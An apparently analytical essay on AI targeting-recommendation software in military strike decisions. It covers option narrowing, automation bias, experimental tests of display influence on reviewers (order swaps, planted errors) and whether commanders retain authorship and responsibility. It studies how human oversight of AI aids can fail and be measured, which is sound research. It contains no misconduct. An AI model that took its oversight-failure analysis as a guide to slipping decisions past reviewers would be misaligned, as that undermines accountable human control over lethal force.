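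A defender of the software can reply that human staffs leave options out too. Richards Heuer, who wrote a widely used book on intelligence analysis, complained that analysts often settle for the first hypothesis that seems good enough, according to Novel Investor's reading notes, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis by Richards J. Heuer Jr*. Heuer's remedy, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, requires analysts to list all the reasonable alternatives before comparing them, which suggests they don't reliably do so on their own. In interviews in the 1980s, Gary Klein found that experienced fire commanders rarely compared options. They usually thought of one that might work and checked it.

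Software can also add options that people would miss. In the flight-planning experiment, the computer's suggestion led pilots to a faster route that four of the ten pilots without suggestions did not choose. The ICRC reports the argument that faster, broader analysis could help armed forces comply with the law and reduce risk to civilians. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, the software proposes several ways to strike a target, chosen to limit danger to civilians and friendly forces, and revises them when the situation changes.

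With five aircraft and four munitions, software can offer 20 combinations for nomination A, but all of them are strikes, and the reviewer still can't choose to follow the truck. A staff that offers one strike, one capture and one plan to keep watching gives her only three options, but they are different kinds of action. The defender's reply therefore counters the claim that software always narrows the option set, but it doesn't address the concern that software built to nominate targets leaves out everything except strikes.

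Software can also repeat the same omission everywhere. Suppose each of ten headquarters has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a better alternative to a strike. If their staffs work independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same software, which has a 30 per cent chance of leaving the alternative out, and nobody adds it back, the chance that all ten miss it is 30 per cent. Real staffs share doctrine and training, so they aren't independent, but they are less alike than copies of one program. But developers can correct a known omission in every copy at once. A log can also record what each filter removed, whereas staff officers seldom write down the ideas they discarded.

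### A larger supply of lawful targets

An armed force also leaves alone any target it hasn't found. In the theoretical argument mentioned earlier, Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany say that software weakens this source of restraint by finding many more targets that the force may lawfully attack but doesn't have to.

Total destruction could be far greater than before even if the machine makes no mistakes, the reviewer does not defer to it, and every strike is lawful. Shereshevsky considers the danger greatest where hostility between the two sides has already weakened moral and practical restraint. He leaves open whether armed forces in such a war would cause much less destruction without the software, or would strike as many targets as their staffs could find.

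How target-finding software affects the number of strikes depends on what limited them before. Suppose a staff finds two lawful targets a day, and the air force can strike ten. Software that finds 50 could raise the number of strikes from two to ten. If the air force can strike only two, the number stays the same, but the larger supply of targets could reduce harm because the commander can pick the two that endanger the fewest civilians. Researchers with access to military records could test this argument by checking whether strikes rose after a force adopted the software, and whether they rose most where aircraft and munitions were plentiful.

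Shany and Shereshevsky discuss one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm is above a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. If the threshold were five expected casualties, the presumption would apply to nominations A and C, which have six and eight. This rule would be much stronger than the American cut-off values described earlier, which determined only who had to approve a strike. Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would have to define a high-value target and that an enemy might move its forces closer to civilians for protection.

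### Comparing a staff's options with a machine's

In a fair comparison, researchers would give the staff and the software the same problem, such as stopping rocket fire, with the same raw data and deadline. Starting from a list of targets would already exclude many of the alternatives. The researchers would also have to count the people who operate the software among the resources it uses. They should record the options each side discarded, or they might compare the staff's final shortlist with everything the software produced.

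The number of options doesn't show how wide the choice is, since 20 options can all be ways of striking the same truck. Before the test, a separate panel of officers and lawyers could list the feasible courses of action in each scenario and judge which is best. Adding an option that can't be carried out, such as an impossible capture deep in enemy territory, would not count as widening the choice. The panel shouldn't know which options came from the staff and which from the software.

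Researchers would then need to measure the option set and the decision separately:

chance of choosing the best option = chance that it is in the set × chance of choosing it once it is there

Suppose the best option appears in 60 per cent of the staff's sets and 80 per cent of the software's. If commanders choose it 80 per cent of the time when it is on the staff's short list, but only 55 per cent of the time when it is on the software's longer one, they choose the best option in 48 per cent of cases with the staff and 44 per cent with the software, even though the software's sets include it more often. Adding a third group, in which the staff writes its own list before seeing the software's, could show whether combining the two helps or causes a slowdown like the one Endsley and Kaber found.

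The scenarios would also have to include some in which the best decision is to wait, warn people or leave the target alone. If a strike were always the right answer, leaving the other options out of the software would not make decisions worse.

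## How can one test whether the display is making the choice?

A headquarters can easily count how many nominations its reviewers approve. A high approval rate proves little, though, because it is what one would expect from good software and also from an inattentive reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. One studies the files and rejects 50 nominations, including 40 of the wrong ones. The other rejects 50 at random:

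| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 40 | 2.5 |
| Sound nominations rejected | 10 | 47.5 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 10 | 47.5 |

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts airport screening decisions into four outcomes: threats found, threats missed, false alarms and harmless bags correctly cleared.

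Frequent rejections don't prove good judgment either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes several studies in which people often overrode the software. In one, some judges outperformed the algorithm, but underperforming judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, even though such an address hardly predicted misconduct. That study covered only 62 judges.

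Researchers can't tell why a reviewer approved a wrong nomination even from a full count of the four outcomes. She may have misread the image, or she may have trusted the score beside it. To find out, researchers have to change the display while keeping the evidence the same.

### Swapping two nominations

In the invented queue, the air-defence radar (D) has an expected value of 7.11 and the command post (B) has 7.04. If the software lists D first for a random half of reviewers and B first for the rest, any difference beyond chance in how often the two groups choose D comes from its position.

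Search engines use the same method. In the examination model, a click requires a user to examine a result and then to want it. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separate the two by sometimes swapping the top result with one further down:

click rate in first place = chance of examining first place × chance of a click once examined

click rate at rank *r* = chance of examining rank *r* × chance of a click once examined

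The last term is the same in both lines because random swaps don't change the average quality of the results that move. Dividing the second line by the first therefore gives the chance of examining rank *r* relative to the chance of examining first place.

For seven days, researchers moved the top result on a live search engine for scientific articles to a random position between 1 and 21. They estimated that users were about an eighth as likely (0.12) to examine a result in the least-examined position as at the top. This figure is approximate because the researchers smoothed their estimates with overall click rates, which also depend on the quality of the results.

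The division isolates attention only if position doesn't affect how people judge a result once they have seen it. If a reviewer also trusts the top nomination more, the ratio combines attention and trust. It still measures how much the order affects selection. A log of the files the reviewer opened could help separate the two causes.

Swapping items that are far apart in a list makes the list worse for the people using it. *Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (2021) describes a method that swaps only neighbouring items and still gives consistent estimates of relative position effects. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports that results from random swaps were easier to explain and trust because the method is simple. That simplicity would also help with commanders, who may be reluctant to accept a conclusion from a complicated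 statistical model.

Researchers can also estimate position effects without deliberately swapping items. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) uses logs from several versions of a ranking program. If one version would put an item third and another would put it fourth, the choice of version acts like a swap. In tests on Google Drive's search and a search engine for scientific papers, this method gave better estimates than earlier ones.

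The method works only if each version handled the same mix of cases. If an armed force updates its targeting software just as the fighting moves from open country into a town, reviewers might approve fewer nominations because civilians are closer, and an analyst could mistake this for an effect of the new ranking. Running both versions at once and randomly assigning queues to them would solve the problem, but it would turn the log study into a live experiment.

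An average across all queues can also mislead, because the order of a target queue might affect choices much more during a rocket attack than on a quiet morning. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the log method to position effects that vary with context.

Swapping the order of two nominations is least objectionable when they are nearly tied, but testing only near-ties may overstate the display's influence. A reviewer who finds two targets equally good may take the first, which does little harm if they really are equal. The swap would then show a strong position effect even if she always chose correctly between unequal targets. A simulator should therefore also include pairs with a clear difference.

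Targets that tie in the ranking formula may still differ in other ways that matter. B and D have almost the same expected value, but planners expect three civilian casualties from a strike on B and none from a strike on D.

### How many cases a swap test needs

In the earlier example of the examination model, moving the ammunition store from third to fourth place reduced its chance of selection from 30 to 20 per cent. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, known as 80 per cent power, and accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing an effect when there is none. The standard formula gives:

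cases in each order = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The test needs about 580 queues in total, so 58 officers could complete it in a simulator by reviewing ten each.

Researchers would need far more cases to detect a smaller effect, about 1,250 in each order for a fall from 30 to 25 per cent. A test with 50 cases in each order would usually miss even the ten-point fall, so a headquarters shouldn't treat a null result from such a test as reassurance.

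The formula also assumes independent decisions, but one officer may approve almost everything and another almost nothing. If each officer reviews 20 queues in only one order, and decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample nearly doubles, to about 570 cases in each order. Showing every officer both orders avoids most of this increase, because each officer's habits then affect both sides of the comparison.

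### Before and after the score

Researchers can measure the influence of a confidence score by recording a reviewer's estimate and decision before and after she sees the score, then calculating her weight of advice.

As in the cadet study, people who keep their answer may already have agreed with the advice. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study from 2019 in which participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. If their first predictions had matched the advice in a hypothetical 80 per cent of cases, they would have changed 35 per cent of the predictions that differed from it.

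Asking participants for a first judgment may also alter their final one. Researchers can check this by asking only half of the participants for a first judgment and comparing the final judgments of the two halves.

This test misses anything that influenced her before the first question. If nomination B was at the top of the queue when she made her first estimate, its position may already have affected her.

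### A reviewer who never sees the recommendation

Another approach is to show a second reviewer the same case without the recommendation. Two people will sometimes disagree even when they see the same screen, so the comparison needs a baseline. Suppose pairs in which neither reviewer sees the recommendation disagree on 15 per cent of nominations, while pairs in which one reviewer sees it disagree on 25 per cent. Only the extra ten percentage points suggest that the recommendation made a difference.

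Courts have tried a version of this test with real decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomising whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation, then comparing the decisions of people alone, people with AI and AI alone. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score used by judges. Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

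An average effect close to zero can hide changes in opposite directions. Imai and Jiang found tentative signs that the score made judges less likely to be unnecessarily harsh towards women, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. A targeting display could likewise increase strikes on launchers and reduce strikes on workshops without changing the overall approval rate.

A recommendation is harder to hide in a target queue than in a courtroom. A judge has to decide about every defendant, with or without a score, but a building appears in a target queue because the software or an analyst has already proposed it. If researchers removed F's score and label, the second reviewer would still know that F had been proposed as a target. To hide the recommendation, researchers would need to mix the proposed buildings with ordinary ones that had not been proposed.

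### Planting known errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs or knives into images of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices the threat and gives immediate feedback. It is also meant to counter the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, as real bombs are.

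Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected images also found more of the real items, so the projected images measured a relevant skill. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79 per cent) than of the projected ones.

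A few planted errors are not enough to assess one person. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. That took 159 tests per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when most screeners scored so well that they were difficult to tell apart.

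If 2 per cent of nominations in an exercise were planted errors and a reviewer saw 200 nominations a day, she would need 25 days to see 100 errors. A headquarters could compare two displays much sooner by combining the results of many reviewers.

People can also learn to recognise the test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34 per cent had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those projected onto bags. If every planted school in a targeting exercise had unusually sharp edges, reviewers could score well by looking for sharp edges.

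Planted tests can also show when performance drops. *Newsletter 19* (2018) from CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, cites a study using projected images in which screeners with a high workload found fewer threats after ten minutes.

Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, because the airport's system gave only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags did break the rules, for example by containing too much liquid. A targeting exercise should include sound nominations and count how many of them reviewers reject. It should also ask reviewers for their reasons, because a reviewer who rejects a planted school thinking it is an empty warehouse has prevented the strike by luck. Another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of language models that check recommendations, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the actual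 fault.

Planted errors show whether reviewers catch mistakes, but researchers also need to vary the display to measure its effect. They could give the same wrongly labelled school a score of 0.92 for half of the participants and 0.66 for the rest, then compare how many in each half catch the error. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with this structure, in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grading error and were less likely to correct it if they believed an AI had made it.

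The software can also miss a genuine target. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a set of five visual search experiments, found that people had more trouble noticing the software's misses than its false detections. An exercise in which every error is a false nomination would therefore omit the errors that are harder to notice. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, cite mammogram studies in which inaccurate prompts increased both missed cancers and false alarms, so a good test needs both misses and false nominations.

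### Why live testing is difficult

Airports can show screeners a fictional bomb during normal work because missing it does no harm. If a reviewer approves a fictional nomination in a live target queue, the software has to withdraw it before anyone fires. A single failure of that safeguard could kill people, so fictional nominations should be used only in exercises.

Randomly swapping the order of recommendations in live queues would also be hard to defend. In the earlier example, listing the ammunition store first led to 0.8 more expected civilian casualties per queue than listing the radar first. A test that listed the store first in 290 live queues would therefore cause 232 more expected civilian casualties than always listing the radar first.

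Once staff suspect that listing the store first leads to deaths, they should list the radar first and measure the effect of the order in a simulator. A researcher could argue for randomising the live order instead, since this would reduce the harm at a headquarters that always lists the store first, but it would still put the store first in some queues. Swapping the order in live use is easier to justify for two fixed military targets with the same value and no civilians nearby, but the results may not apply to harder cases.

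Even outside an experiment, it can be hard to know which targets were genuine. A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building was, and the nominations that reviewers rejected may never be checked. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* deals with a similar gap in the courts, where researchers can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Swaps can still show whether the display changed a choice, since this doesn't require knowing which target was genuine, but they can't show whether the change was an improvement.

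People may also perform better when they recognise a test. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local staff ran them. Officials at seven of the ten airports the auditors contacted said they had difficulty finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A targeting exercise run by the reviewers' own headquarters could overstate their performance in the same way.

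A testing programme also needs someone to collect and study the results. GAO found that nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no data on projected images in 2013, and that the responsible agency did not look for national trends. GAO reports that the agency has since fixed the reporting gap.

Outsiders may never see the results. GAO could not publish the airport scores, and in DHS OIG (2015) the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security supported classifying covert-test results and any analysis of them as secret. Armed forces would have at least as much reason to hide how often their reviewers miss an error. They might be more willing to publish a relative figure, such as how much less often reviewers choose a target when it moves down one place in the ranking, because an enemy could learn less from it.

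### Simulators and past cases

Simulators can support all four tests, and officers could review real past cases in them as well as invented ones. Existing logs and live queues are more limited:

| Test | Simulator | Existing logs | Live queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two nominations | Any pair | Only if software versions ranked comparable nominations differently | Hard to defend, except perhaps for true ties |
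| Record judgments before and after the score | Yes | Only if the software saved a first estimate | Yes, if there is time |
| Hide the recommendation from a second reviewer | Yes | Only if someone had already reviewed cases this way | Yes, as an extra check |
| Plant wrong nominations | Yes | Errors that staff discovered later can take their place | Too dangerous |

Invented cases have a known right answer, but the reviewer knows that nobody will die if she gets one wrong. Past cases are more realistic, but researchers should choose ones where later evidence established what the target was, which excludes many of the most doubtful nominations. Officers may also recognise a well-known mistake and remember the answer.

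Errors discovered later let researchers test real decisions made by people who didn't know anyone would study them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines one such error at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, so the researchers calculated the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

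The result may not apply to a reviewer who sees only a label and a number, because the hotline staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. But a headquarters that discovers its software used an outdated map could do the same analysis by rerunning the software with the corrected map, identifying the nominations whose scores change, and checking whether reviewers had approved them less often than similar nominations with correct scores. This requires a log of the order, scores, labels and default that each reviewer saw, as well as her decision.

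## Is the decision still the commander's own?

A swap test can show that officers strike a target more often when it moves up the list. To judge whether a commander who strikes that target has made the decision himself, we also need to know what makes a decision someone's own. Philosophers, lawyers and automation researchers disagree about this, and four of their answers are relevant to a target queue.

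Suppose a commander with one munition left must choose between nominations C, the ammunition store, and D, the air-defence radar. The software lists C just above D because C has a slightly higher confidence score, although D has the higher military value and striking it would endanger no civilians. He strikes C, where eight civilian casualties are expected.

### No list is neutral

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, arrange it at random, make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would have chosen anyway. Many customers have no firm preference until they see the food in some order, so she often can't follow the last option, even though it sounds the most respectful. Since she has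 to pick an order, Sunstein and Thaler want her to pick one that helps her customers and leaves them free to take something else.

A staff officer who briefs a commander on C before D also influences the commander's choice, and staffs did this long before they had software. If every way of presenting options has some influence, the decision still seems to be the commander's own when the queue leaves the commander free to choose D.

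However, some orders are worse than others, even though some order is unavoidable. Sunstein and Thaler were mainly defending attempts to improve people's own welfare. A diner who takes the cake because it comes first harms only himself, but a commander who strikes C because it comes first harms eight people who had no part in the decision. His choice is also not just a matter of preference, since the rule in Additional Protocol I would require him to strike D if the two targets offered a similar advantage.

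Sunstein and Thaler could accept all of this. They also mention "libertarian benevolence", the use of defaults, framing and starting points to protect vulnerable third parties. Listing the target with the lowest civilian harm first would be an example. On this view, the problem is that the targets are badly ordered, and a better order would fix it.

That is a good answer to the concern for civilians, but it doesn't settle whose decision it is. If the better order leads the commander to choose D only because D is now higher, the outcome improves, but he contributes as little to the decision as before. Sunstein and Thaler accept that autonomy matters in its own right, but they don't think it should override every concern about consequences.

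### Influence that bypasses deliberation

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, distinguish the freedom to choose among options from control over one's own deliberation. A designer can leave every option open and still reduce that control, because the choice then partly reflects the designer's tactics. They also reject the cafeteria argument, which defends deliberately arranging options on the grounds that any arrangement influences choice. They accept that chance influences everyone, but see an important difference between chance and another person deliberately exploiting a flaw in someone's reasoning.

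Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Karen Yeung (2017) uses the word "hypernudge" for software that keeps adjusting what each user sees based on data about that user. A targeting system of this kind might detect that one commander approves whatever has a green bar and another approves whatever comes first, and tailor each display accordingly. The two officers could not discover this by comparing screens, because their screens would differ anyway.

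An ordinary queue is not manipulative by Susser et al.'s definition, since a designer who sorts by score isn't trying to exploit anyone. But the queue can still influence the commander's choice, so the worry about autonomy could remain.

A harder problem is that much good judgment also bypasses deliberation. A red warning light makes a pilot look up before he has reasoned about it, and an experienced fire commander may leave a building on a hunch. If every influence that bypasses deliberation weakened autonomy, experts would have less autonomy than beginners. A defender can reply that the hunch responds to heat and smoke, which are reasons to leave. C ranks above D because its score is 0.02 higher, which is hardly a reason to endanger eight people. The commander would also still endorse reacting to the warning light after learning how it works, but he might be embarrassed to learn that a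 target's place in the third row had influenced him.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, extend this concern to people who notice contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows the patient smokes, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign. The software classifies it as benign, and she discharges the patient because she considers the software a better authority than herself. She has acted against her own assessment of the evidence.

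In one trust game, participants first judged whether another player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated in the control group, compared with 44 per cent when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect. The AI label influenced people who had already formed a view, but some may have reasonably assumed that the AI had found a pattern they had missed.

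Deference can also save lives. Suppose a commander and the software disagree about 100 objects, and the software is right about 70 of them. The commander will make 70 mistakes if he always follows his own judgment and 30 if he always follows the software. People living near those objects would have good reason to want him to defer.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes rational. They object to a commander whose only justification is that the software has usually been right. In their view, he owes the people at risk a justification based on the facts of their case. If he weighs those facts and still follows the software, the decision remains his. In the example, weighing them would be worth the time if it helped him recognise some of the 30 cases in which the software was wrong. If it only made him override the software more often, more people would die, and the only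 benefit would be his sense that the decision was his own.

### Control over the whole system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask whether people and machines together respond to the right reasons. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which has two conditions. A person's way of deciding must respond to strong reasons in a wide enough range of circumstances, and it must be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may fail the first condition, because he can see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. Brainwashing and what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call "strong nudging" both undermine ownership.

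They turn these conditions into requirements for a system. One, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must change when the relevant human reasons or the facts change. As an example of failure, they describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

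A queue sorted by confidence does not track civilian harm. If a market opens beside the ammunition store and the expected casualties from a strike rise from eight to eighty, C's score stays at 0.81 and C still ranks above D. The headquarters might still track the harm, if the commander reads the casualty column or a lawyer stops the strike. Researchers could test this by changing the casualty figure in a simulator and seeing whether the decisions change. If commanders struck C in 60 per cent of the trials with eight expected casualties and 55 per cent of those with eighty, the headquarters would hardly be tracking the harm.

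The other requirement, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be the one who approves the strike. Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A driver too drunk to steer is still responsible because he chose to start drinking while sober. A commander who hides every nomination below 0.80 in the morning could likewise be responsible for failing to consider D in the afternoon.

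Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the two kinds of understanding can be split between people, so that no one has both. The designers of the queue may know that its order ignores civilian harm but assume that commanders will check for it. The commander may know he will have to answer for the strike but believe the software has already accounted for that harm. Nobody then meets the tracing condition, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

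A system can meet this account's conditions for meaningful human control while the commander does almost nothing. If the designers built a queue that gave civilian harm the correct weight, and understood their responsibility for it, the system could track the designers' reasons and trace back to them even if the commander clicked on whatever came first.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept that consequence, because they think people far from the strike in time and place can control it. They want someone able and motivated to prevent harm. That is a sensible aim for a weapon system, but it means a strike can be under human control without being the commander's decision.

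Some systems may also be too opaque for anyone to understand fully. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people with good character, trained judgment and minimal knowledge of such a system can still use it responsibly. Their view is compatible with tracing, which requires people to understand what the system can do but not every calculation it makes. Their approach gives less protection against failures nobody foresaw. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have predicted, and a human avoids a tragedy by watching the video. The check works because the person can see the evidence and has time to look at it.

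### Orders to defer

Kahn and her co-authors place more of the blame on the organisation. *What is Human in Judgment?* attributes errors to senior leaders' decisions rather than operator bias if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. CSET's 2024 report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which Kahn also co-wrote, makes a similar point by comparing the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same tools very differently, and that their doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias.

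Civilian institutions encourage deference too. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. A commander who expects an inquiry every time he departs from the ranking has a similar reason to strike C, even if the display hasn't misled him and he believes D is the better target.

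The same reasoning applies to the reports about Israel's Lavender system. If operators had no realistic chance to check its output, Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. The legal journal JUSTICE describes Israeli procedures that confine AI to early intelligence gathering and require corroboration and legal review before an attack. Those procedures would answer much of the criticism if staff followed them, but written procedures can't show how long anyone spent on a particular file.

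The main difficulty for this position is that people favour the top of a list even when nobody has told them to, as the hotel customers and the Dublin students did. If a headquarters abolished every rule that favours the software, commanders might still strike C more often when it comes first.

Kahn and her co-authors could reply that someone in the organisation also chose the order of the list. With that reply, they would keep the blame on senior leaders but concede that the display affects the choice. CSET acknowledges that organisational efforts can reduce automation bias but do not rule out mishaps.

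*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests using team experiments to test the role of procedures. Researchers could tell half the teams to approve anything scoring above a threshold unless they have strong grounds to object, and tell the rest to judge each nomination afresh. They would vary the order of C and D in both groups. If the order affected both groups equally, changing the instructions would not be enough to remove its effect.

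### Three tests for one strike

These disagreements suggest three questions to ask about any particular choice:

- **Fair presentation:** would the commander have chosen the same target from a different but equally fair display?
- **Endorsement:** would he stand by the choice after learning how the display affected it?
- **Access:** could he have reached the alternatives with the time and tools he had?

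An equally fair display gives the same information and makes each option about as easy to examine. Swapping C and D qualifies, but hiding the casualty column does not. Nobody can rerun one commander's decision from the beginning, but results from many commanders set a minimum for how often the order mattered. Suppose 60 of every 100 commanders strike C when it is above D, and 40 of every 100 do so when it is below. At most 40 of those 60 would have struck C in either order, so at least 20 of the 60 strikes depended on its position:

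minimum share that depended on position = (60 − 40) ÷ 60 ≈ 33%

If we know nothing else about this commander, there is at least a one-in-three chance that his strike on C fails the test. But a commander who picks D from the lower row would also have picked it from the higher row, as long as moving a target up never stops anyone from choosing it.

Someone could apply the endorsement test by showing the commander those figures and the record for D. If he says he would now strike D, his earlier choice fails the test. He might instead explain that the store supplies launchers firing on his troops, and that he would strike it again.

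He could sincerely explain why he chose C and still be wrong. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. It is therefore better to ask a commander before the strike, when he has less to defend, whether he would accept being influenced by the order of the list.

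The access test comes from the definition of a nudge. *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid". The commander can easily avoid the list's influence if D is one row down, its file takes a minute to read and he has ten minutes. He can't if a filter hides D or the aircraft must turn back in 30 seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues use a similar standard for evidence. They count it as accessible if someone with the expertise for the job could recognise its significance with enough effort, but not if workload or design makes it unreasonably hard to find.

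The tests can give different answers about the same strike on C:

| What happened | Fair presentation | Endorsement | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| He opened only C, and regrets it after reading about D | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Under rocket fire, he knowingly decided to take targets in the order listed | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A filter hid D, but he would have preferred C anyway because it supplies the launchers | Passes | Passes | Fails |
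| He compared both and would have chosen C in either order, but only because of the word "priority", which he later learns the software adds to every store | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The commander under rocket fire is like someone who decides by tossing a coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that such a person can't blame the coin, because he knew it was random and chose to rely on it. The commander likewise made his own decision to follow the list, even though the selection of C depended on its position. That decision would be harder to defend if he had time to compare the two files.

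When a filter hid D, the commander got the result he would have wanted, but by luck. Another commander with the same screen might have preferred D and had no way to choose it. Hausman and Welch's concern about deliberation would not cover this case, because the commander may have deliberated well about everything he could see.

The fair-presentation test detects only the effect of the feature that researchers vary. Swapping the order would not reveal the effect of the "priority" label, because the label stays with C wherever C appears. The commander learns of that effect only when someone tells him where the word came from.

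Of the three tests, endorsement is the most relevant to whether a choice is the commander's own, provided that he understands the influence and has had a real chance to reach the alternatives. Access is the easiest for a headquarters to check, since a log can show what the filter removed and how much time was left. The fair-presentation test helps most when nobody knows there is an influence to endorse or reject.

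A decision can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. A commander could compare C and D carefully, learn everything about the display and still choose C because he wanted revenge on the town. The decision would be entirely his own, which would make him more to blame for the eight expected casualties.

### Feeling in control

A commander's sense of agency is the feeling of causing what happens, which is different from authorship. Researchers often measure this feeling indirectly, by asking people to judge the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone a fraction of a second later. People tend to judge the delay as shorter if they pressed the key voluntarily.

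Emilie Caspar and colleagues used this measure in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Participants could press a key to take money from another person or give that person a painful electric shock. They judged the delay before the tone to be longer when the experimenter ordered them to press a particular key than when they chose freely. In a 2020 study of military personnel, Caspar and colleagues concluded that working in a strict hierarchy may weaken the sense of agency in general, but that trained officers had a stronger sense of agency.

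Bruno Berberian and colleagues found a similar reduction with machines in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). People supervised a simulated aircraft at several levels of automation, and their sense of agency fell as the automation increased.

These findings fit Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's concern that commanders may not feel a system's actions are their own. If procedures and automation both weaken that sense of ownership, a commander who approves a proposed strike on C under a standing order may be less inclined to ask why D is ranked lower. None of the experiments tested this. They measured how people judged intervals of a fraction of a second after a key press, whereas a targeting decision may take minutes and have effects the commander never sees.

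The measure is also in dispute. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found that people judged the delay as shorter even when they only watched a virtual hand press the button. The measure may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another rather than a feeling of having acted.

Even a perfect measure of how much control a commander feels would not show whose decision it was. The lawyers who threw loaded dice felt that they had freely chosen the sentences they gave. A commander can feel fully in control when the order of a list determines whether he picks C or D, or feel little control after thinking hard and rejecting the software's top recommendation.

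### Who answers for the strike

A commander may remain responsible for a strike even if little of the decision was his own. The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If D was one row down and he had time to read its file, the list's influence doesn't excuse him from comparing the two targets.

His responsibility is less clear if the filter hid D. Commanders are generally judged in law on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so he may not be to blame for missing a target he could not have known about. But he would bear some of the blame if he had set the filter himself, or if he knew it hid low-scoring targets and never asked what they were.

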